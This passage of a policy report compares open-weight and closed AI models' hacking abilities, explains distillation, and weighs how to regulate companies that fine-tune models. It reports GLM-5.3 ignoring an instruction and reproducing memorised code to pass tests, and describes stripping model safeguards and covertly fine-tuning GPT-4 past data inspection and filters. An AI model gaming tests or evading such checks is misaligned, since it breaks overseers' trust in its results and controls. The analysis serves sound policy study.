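| Price per narrow task, where both models always succeeded | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

UK AISI summarizes this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This understates V4-Pro's lag, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new, and V4-Pro still fell short of it on the network. The seven-month upper figure therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others may be further behind.

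The result on the narrow tasks is more reliable than the one on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and the closest closed models stayed the same when UK AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each. UK AISI has only a few simulated networks, and when a model stalls on one, the testers can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so every model would probably do worse against a well-run company.

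UK AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The prices are the developers' advertised rates, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, where costs may differ. Even so, the price difference is large. For the price of one network run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, although the extra runs help only with tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes complete. The study measured only hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from it.

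A shorter lag need not mean a smaller gap in ability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If task length doubles every d months, a lag of m months leaves the frontier ahead by a factor of

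2^(m/d)

With the older figures, a lag of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of eight months, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. With the newer figures, the factor is 1.8 to 2.8. On this rough calculation, the time lag shrank, but open-weight models fell slightly further behind in ability because the frontier had started moving faster.

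### Kimi K3 and the harder tests

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, at first only as a service, and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before then. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test built by Carnegie Mellon University.

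An exploit is a program or piece of input that turns a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for each stage of an exploit it reaches. An early stage is crashing the browser. Later stages are reading and changing memory that should be off limits, then controlling the order in which the program's instructions run. At the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the target.

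| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage, of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from the earlier stages, so the scores understate the difference that matters most to an attacker.

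Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had succeeded in six and seven. With only one success in ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. But the result shows that the model can carry out an entire attack on a small, poorly defended network by itself once given initial access. Only four publicly released closed models had done so before.

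The two institutes called their results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare ability, but the public can't use them in that state. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

SaferAI, a non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, so the comparison of their hacking abilities is incomplete, but a criminal would have met the same refusals. SaferAI's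 Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The same article reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of ways to completely bypass the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix those weaknesses for every user at once, whereas Z.ai can do so only on its own service.

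### Why different tests give different gaps

On general tests, Kimi K3 matched or slightly trailed the frontier models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Jack Clark of Anthropic noted in a newsletter, *Import AI 465*. It was far behind on the hardest hacking tests. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in hacking than it did overall. CAISI (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. So hacking isn't always where open-weight models are weakest, and a single figure for the lag can hide large differences between skills.

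The length of the task explains part of the difference. Most general tests consist of separate questions, so a model that makes slightly more mistakes scores slightly lower. In a long attack, one mistake that the model can't correct ends the run. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would finish about 72% of its runs (0.99³² ≈ 0.72), and a model at 93% would finish about 10%. Those figures are close to the real results for the best closed model and for Kimi K3. The real steps vary in difficulty, but the example shows how a gap of six points on short questions could become a gap of about 62 points on a long task.

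Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, a practice people in the industry call "benchmaxxing". Clark thought Kimi K3 had some of the brittleness that results, and suggested that open-weight models sometimes don't generalise as well as the best closed ones. Clark's employer competes with Moonshot, and this quality of generalisation is hard to define and even harder to measure. But the low scores on unfamiliar, difficult tasks are what one would expect if Clark were right.

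A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Irregular, an AI security firm, gave programming problems to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, and told it not to reproduce existing code from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reproduced code from memory anyway in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Tests that use old public software flaws could be misleading in the same way, because the solutions may be in the training data.

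Newly made tests avoid that problem, and open-weight models did best on one of them. The Israeli company A Security planted flaws in web applications it had built for the test, then asked seven models to exploit them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. None of the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, averaged higher than GLM-5.3. But A Security tested no Anthropic model, and it ran each model inside its own four-agent system, with a prepared list of leads. This setup supplies much of the planning that The Last Ones leaves to the model. A criminal group could build a similar system, so the test may be a fair guide to routine attacks on websites, though it is weak evidence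 of who leads at the hardest work.

### Whether open models matched the April jump

The most capable closed models improved sharply in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model had improved most in multi-step attacks. The Decoder reported that on AISI's expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71% and Mythos Preview 69%, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4 and 49% for Claude Opus 4.7.

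UK AISI's July study covered open-weight models that matched closed models from before this jump. The institute declined to predict whether later open-weight models would make the same jump. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic then tested the model on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer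 and colleagues, 2026), concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the open.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter rules on how rivals copy its models, so its findings aren't enough on their own, but others found much the same. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting back from August, that makes it roughly level with the leading American systems of April. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

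Anthropic's researchers also tested GLM-5.3 on real software. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a web page read any file on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, using eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the models can do this but not how often they succeed.

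Two other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that would be January or February, before the jump.

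An open-weight model had probably matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by the end of August, near the start of the predicted period. The evidence is much weaker for long attacks on networks, where Mythos Preview had improved most. Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures", but Irregular's and Barry's results don't support that.

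Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence of harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. After a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in late October, Lambert largely stood by that view but was "nervous about it". Defenders also use these models to look for flaws, so a rise in disclosures doesn't measure how many attacks GLM-5.3 has made possible.

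Meanwhile, the closed developers had improved their own models. In Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 on a broad index of tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. A recent change in the index accounts for a little of the difference. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find it harder to learn from American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 1 December, puts the lag at about six and a half months across dozens of tests.

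| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, late 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 to 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 and US models, hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Chinese and US models, general ability | About 6.5 |

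The estimates use different tests, so the table can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But all of them are under nine months, and Congress could easily take longer than that to pass a bill, even one that most of the three sponsors would consider fast.

### How distillation works

Distillation is one way to follow the frontier cheaply. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. When the teacher is a closed model belonging to another company, the process usually runs like this:

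1. The developer writes or generates a large number of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as programming or using software tools.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the teacher's ordinary paid service and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers. A program can do much of this automatically where there is a clear test, for example by running the code.
4. It fine-tunes the student on what is left, so that the student becomes more likely to give the same answers.
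5. It may then use reinforcement learning to let the student practise, sometimes with the teacher marking the attempts.

In the fourth step, training reduces a loss of the same kind that developers use in pretraining. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student thought that token had a 10% chance, it adds 2.3 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At 90% it adds only 0.1. As training brings the total down over many examples, the student picks up the teacher's methods as well as its wording.

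A company that distils its own model has an advantage over an outside customer, because it can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, while the customer normally gets only the finished text. Closed developers now also hide much of the reasoning their models do before answering, which is the most useful part of the output for training another model.

Distillation is far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, because the developer of the teacher model has already paid for the experiments that failed. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The disputes are about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

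### The accusations of 2026

In June, researchers at the security software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. According to Tom's Hardware, several of China's leading developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

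Outsiders can't easily decide who is right. A model trained on another model's answers often picks up its phrasing, but so does a model trained on web pages full of chatbot answers. The best evidence would be the closed developer's records of who sent which prompts, which are private. "Illegal" is also a strong word for conduct that may only break a company's terms of service.

If Kratsios is right, distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests. A model trained on Claude's answers would therefore learn plenty about programming and general knowledge but very little about building exploits. UK AISI and CAISI saw these abilities in the American models only because they tested them with the filters off.

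This is plausible, but a simpler explanation for the same scores is that Moonshot may not have put much effort into hacking ability. GLM-5.2 also fits the theory poorly. Graphistry suspected it of copying two American models, yet CAISI found that its hacking ability was closer to the frontier than its general ability.

GLM-5.3 suggests that blocking distillation delays open-weight models only briefly. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all its gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Exploit building suits that kind of training because a program can check whether an exploit worked, so the model doesn't need a stronger model's answers to learn from. Within about two months, Z.ai went from a model that took none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws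 to the last stage to one that succeeded about as often as Mythos Preview. Biology may be different. A computer can't check as easily whether a pathogen would work, so filtering a stronger model's answers could delay the models that learn from them for longer.

None of this needs a training run anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, which is a problem for regulators. New York's legislature recognized this when it included distilled models in its 2025 bill, but it then dropped the provision.

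### Whether scale advantages shrink

A group at MIT argues that smaller developers would catch up even if nobody copied anybody. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a scaling law for the pretraining loss L of a model trained with C operations:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, but each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Halving this reducible part takes almost 90 times as much compute.

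The paper then imagines two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. The small one spends $1,000 on every new model. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips, which give 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold. Putting those rates into the scaling law gives these results:

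| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, even though the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. In the tenth year, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as it did in the third, but its lead is less than half as large. Under an older scaling law, in which compute helps more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years.

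People who only want to run a model, not train one, catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can afford to run grows ninefold a year, until the user can run the best one available. Their evidence on running models is fairly good, because models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer on a public leaderboard to the best models at any price. They found the data on training inconclusive, and the gap there may be constant or even widening.

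The argument depends on both developers learning to predict the same fixed body of human text, which limits how far one can pull ahead of the other. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let a developer keep training beyond that text, and the paper acknowledges that its conclusion may not hold then. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 was far more capable, so a narrowing gap in loss is weak evidence that the gap in ability is narrowing too.

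A small difference in loss may also matter more in a contest than on an exam. A defender whose model misses one flaw in a thousand can still lose to an attacker whose model finds it. Gundlach and colleagues also show that large developers keep their advantage longer on tasks with many steps, which fits the results on The Last Ones.

Their model also assumes that both developers make the same algorithmic progress. That was reasonable when researchers published most of their methods, but frontier developers now keep many secret, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is using its own AI to find more. The models Anthropic and OpenAI have not released are reportedly far stronger than their public ones, so the true frontier is further ahead than the lags in this section imply. If that lead grows, the most capable AI will stay inside a few companies for longer, and supervising those companies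 will be more worthwhile.

A growing lead for frontier models would not make open-weight models safer. Whether a model can help someone attack a hospital depends on the model's abilities and the hospital's defences, and hardly at all on whether a better model exists. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a model's exploit-building ability to selected defenders. Less than five months later, an open-weight model with that ability was free to download.

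## Fine-tuned models and who answers for them

By the end of August 2026, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, was selling a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with many safeguards removed. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company advertises it for hacking and testing work that other models refuse. A spokesperson said the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. No federal rule in the United States requires particular safeguards, so Abliteration could decide which ones to keep.

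Abliteration is a downstream developer because it modifies a model that another company trained. Such developers can add to the risk by weakening the original developer's safeguards or by giving the model new abilities. Fine-tuning can do both, and so can some methods that change a model without further training.

### Removing safeguards

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so anyone who undoes the refusals gets a model about as capable as before.

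By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the early results. One group did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards. A company might therefore fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and, without noticing, make it more willing to help with a crime.

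Removal has since become easier. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered models in May 2026. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprints the Financial Times article, reports that the newspaper's journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, with a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

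The tests are better evidence of how easily safeguards can be removed than of how much harm follows. The newspaper reported that the models answered, but that doesn't establish that the answers would have worked. Many of the downloads were probably for harmless purposes, including security work that closed models refuse. But removal isn't limited to old or weak models. The tool's creator removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and Google described the technique as a known problem for all open models.

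### Adding abilities

Further training can also make a model better at a task. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues that measured such improvements as "compute-equivalent gains". A gain of five means that a change raised a model's test score as much as five times the training compute would have. Most of the techniques in the study had gains above five, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

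Developer B, the invented company, published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose someone else fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²³ operations, or 1% more, and the gain on some task equals that from a fivefold increase in training computation. On that task the model now performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold, although the actual total is only 3.03 × 10²⁵. These gains apply to particular tests, so the model won't have improved that much at everything. Some of the techniques that produce them, such as connecting the model to tools, involve no training at all.

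GLM-5.3 is a recent example of added ability. It is better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, and Z.ai says the improvement came from further training of the same base model. Z.ai was modifying its own model, but it had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so another company with enough chips and skill could have tried the same thing. Few could have done it as well, because while removing safeguards takes minutes, teaching a model to build exploits takes good practice problems, reliable scoring and a capable team.

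Fine-tuning also offers a way around the thresholds for original developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list it among four ways to reach frontier abilities with less training compute than the law's threshold. A company can start from a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model it already has, or use more compute when running the model.

### How much control the original developer keeps

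For open-weight models, fine-tuning further weakens the assumption that companies keep control of a capability after release. The developer can't recall the weights or keep them as they were when it tested them. Toh and Jain note that a safety evaluation covers one version of a model. If other people make a hundred new versions, the original results may not hold for any of them, and nobody has to test them.

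Closed developers keep more control, even when they let customers fine-tune. A customer sends in training examples, and the developer trains a separate version of the model on its own servers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a business in which the developer doesn't share the model's parameters and charges for the fine-tuning and for each use afterwards. The developer can inspect the training examples, test the altered version and shut it down.

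These checks can fail. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. Williams and colleagues describe another group that secretly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of the training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Toh and Jain say that a provider can detect a model altered in this way and easily revoke it, but the GPT-4 experiment suggests that detection is less dependable. Having many customers makes detection harder still. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

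A regulator can reasonably hold a developer responsible for what customers make by fine-tuning its closed models, at least while they use its servers, but it can't expect the same of a company that has published its weights.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

Williams and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anderljung led the 2023 paper that gave the frontier-developer approach its standard form. They still think it makes sense to start with the original developer, because it usually has the money and expertise to reduce risks. But they warn that downstream developers can make rules for original developers ineffective, and they compare three responses.

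Governments could regulate downstream developers directly. Light rules might require these developers to register, or to add a description of their changes to the original model's documentation. Stricter rules might forbid fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons, or require evidence that the altered model is still safe. Similarly, a company that fits new wingtips to a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate showing that the whole aircraft is still safe.

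This would let a regulator act against a company like Abliteration without going through Z.ai. But companies and people who modify models would be harder to regulate than aircraft modifiers, who are few and easy to find. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others, and their makers include multinational companies, academics and individuals. Compliance costs could drive some small firms out of the market, and others might ignore the rules because they expect nobody to check.

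The law could instead require the original developer to guard against later changes, for example by vetting fine-tuning customers, restricting what they can train on, or leaving a safety margin in its own tests. If a company considers a model too dangerous once it scores 50 on some test, and expects fine-tuning to add up to 15 points, it would release only models that score below 35. Vetting customers would resemble European law on explosives, which requires sellers of certain chemicals to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose.

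This leaves the regulator with fewer companies to supervise. Hacker and Holweg also argue, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, that one developer can usually prevent a problem at its source more cheaply than a thousand customers can each deal with it later. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. A developer can test altered versions of an open model before release and withhold the model if the results are bad, but it can't vet the people who download the weights or monitor what they do. A strict duty might also lead developers of closed models to forbid useful modifications or keep customers' conversations for longer than necessary.

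Governments could keep the existing rules, publish voluntary guidance on modifying models safely, and let courts decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Guidance is quick to produce and could later become the basis for binding rules. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw. But careless developers can ignore guidance, and an injured person may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong and that it caused the injury.

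Williams and colleagues recommend combining these approaches in stages. Governments should issue guidance immediately. Any law regulating the original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Regulators should then watch for harm from modified models and impose direct rules if the other measures are not enough.

For that last stage, they sketch a test that would leave most downstream developers alone. It applies only if the original model is already regulated. The downstream developer then has duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reason to think its modification might create an unacceptable risk. A warning from the original developer or a large improvement on dangerous tasks could be such a reason. The downstream developer would have to register, describe its changes, and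 show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken steps to reduce it.

Abliteration openly advertises its changes to the safeguards, so it would plainly meet the second part of the test. It would meet the first part only if the law covered GLM-5.3. If a law covers only models above a compute threshold, the test for modifiers has all the weaknesses of that threshold. A model trained efficiently enough to stay below it could escape regulation, along with everyone who altered the model.

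The word "knowingly" creates another problem. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident, and a firm that never tests its altered model won't know. A firm that does test might bring itself under the law, which gives firms a reason not to test, the bad incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about. Requiring a short standard test after any substantial fine-tuning would remove that incentive, but it would also cover many more firms.

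Waiting for evidence of harm may also be unwise. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in 2025, and thought this might be because proving that a modification caused the damage is difficult. The same difficulty could delay direct rules even if modified models were causing harm. Waiting makes sense for frequent, limited harms, because a regulator can learn from them, but much less sense for a biological attack.

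### The European one-third rule

The EU AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but it doesn't specify how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

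For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is therefore 2 × 10²⁵. A fine-tune that uses 1% of the original training compute takes 6 × 10²³ operations, so the modifier could do about 33 times as much training before crossing the threshold.

The Commission made the line relative because the same training takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the amount of training data. Fine-tuning normally leaves N unchanged, so

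compute for the modification / original compute ≈ new data / original data

To meet the criterion, a modifier would need more than a third as much data as the original developer used, which is more than 5 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. Hardly any fine-tuning comes close, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at first.

Reinforcement learning could change this. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that 40% of the compute for OpenAI's o1 may have gone into training after the first stage, which would be two-thirds as much as the first stage used. A company that added the same proportion of training to somebody else's base model would be well over the threshold.

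If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the line is a third of 10²⁵ for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without. The lower figure can produce an odd result, as the following table shows. The second model in the table falls just short of the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission hasn't designated it.

| Original model | Line if its compute is known | Line if its compute is unknown | A fine-tune costing 1% |
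|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³, below both lines |
| 9 × 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 9 × 10²², above only the second line |

The same light fine-tune of the smaller model counts as minor if the modifier knows how much compute was used to train the original, and as significant if the modifier doesn't. The original developer could prevent this discrepancy by publishing the figure.

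A modifier that becomes a provider takes on the Act's basic documentation and copyright duties, but only for the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the altered one does too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

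### Who answers below the line

Most modifiers stay below the threshold, and the guidelines don't clearly assign responsibility for their changes. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), interprets the guidelines as leaving responsibility with the original provider, even though the provider may not know about the modification and the Act doesn't require anyone to report it to them. Orrick advises providers to protect themselves by contract, which could include requiring customers to report any fine-tuning, submit to audits and repay fines that result from their changes.

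A closed developer can insist on such terms. A developer that publishes its weights may have no dealings with the people who use them, and too many conditions in its licence could disqualify it from the Act's exemptions for open-source models. Models with systemic risk don't get those exemptions anyway, so their developers have less reason to avoid adding conditions, though enforcing them against thousands of strangers would still be hard.

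Orrick notes that the guidelines don't explain how to treat repeated modifications by one company. Ten fine-tunes of 4% each would together use 40% of the original model's training compute, although none would cross the threshold alone. Orrick sensibly recommends that companies keep a running total.

Splitting the work between companies is harder to deal with. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, but the second company added only 22% to the original compute. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would have made the second company a provider because its work took the total past the threshold. They approved of the rule as a way to stop companies dividing up development to avoid their duties. The final guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't include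 it.

The rules are still developing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the degree of change that creates a new model as an open question. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office later said that responsibility may depend on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. The office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

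### What a compute test misses

The one-third rule works best for large projects that rebuild much of a model and worst for removing safeguards, which takes almost no compute. At the price Gundlach and colleagues assumed, $1,000 for about 10²⁰ operations, the $200 spent on Llama 2-Chat would buy about 2 × 10¹⁹. That is a millionth of the one-third threshold for a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The tool in the Financial Times tests doesn't fine-tune the model in the usual sense, so it may use hardly any training compute that the rule could count.

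The test also leaves out ways a company can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, such as rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents. Hacker and Holweg compare a model that searches an ordinary company archive with one that searches a nuclear regulator's files. Neither connection involves any training, but only the one to the nuclear files is likely to create a major new risk.

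They therefore propose a second test alongside compute. A modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong, how bad it would be, how often it might happen and whether anyone would notice in time. Engineers have long used a similar method to look for faults in products. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. It would take on the heaviest duties only if it had changed a systemic risk, such as the model's usefulness for a biological attack. If the model had instead become more likely to invent facts about people, the modifier might take on only the basic duties.

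Under this test, disabling a model's refusals by changing its weights would normally count as substantial. The Commission could arguably reach the same result under its existing guidelines, where the criterion is whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk and the one-third figure is only "indicative". However, the FAQ supports the opposite reading, because it describes the exceptional cases specifically as those above a third. Orrick notes that a company may also take on responsibility by selling an altered model under its own name. Abliteration does this, so if it offers its model in Europe, the Commission has at least two arguments for treating it as the provider. It would help if the Commission said so openly, since the present guidance gives such companies good reason to think they have no duties.

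Regulators can also prohibit a particular result regardless of who produced it. Under amendments to the AI Act, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Someone who modifies a model can't avoid that ban by using little compute. This approach suits material that is always unacceptable, but hacking ability is harder to ban because defenders need the same skills as attackers.

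### What a stricter test would cost small firms

Hacker and Holweg also consider a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tune as substantial until thorough testing showed otherwise. This would catch accidental damage to safeguards, but it would apply to a huge number of businesses. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* cites a forecast that 90% of companies will have deployed at least one fine-tuned language model by 2030. Most will be adapting a model to their own documents or products, with no interest in weapons or hacking.

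An audit is likely to cost a small firm much more in staff time than in computing, especially if the firm needs specialists in biology or computer security. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found that a full audit took minutes to hours of computing for the kinds of fine-tuning it examined, and concluded that auditors' access to the models mattered more than computing time.

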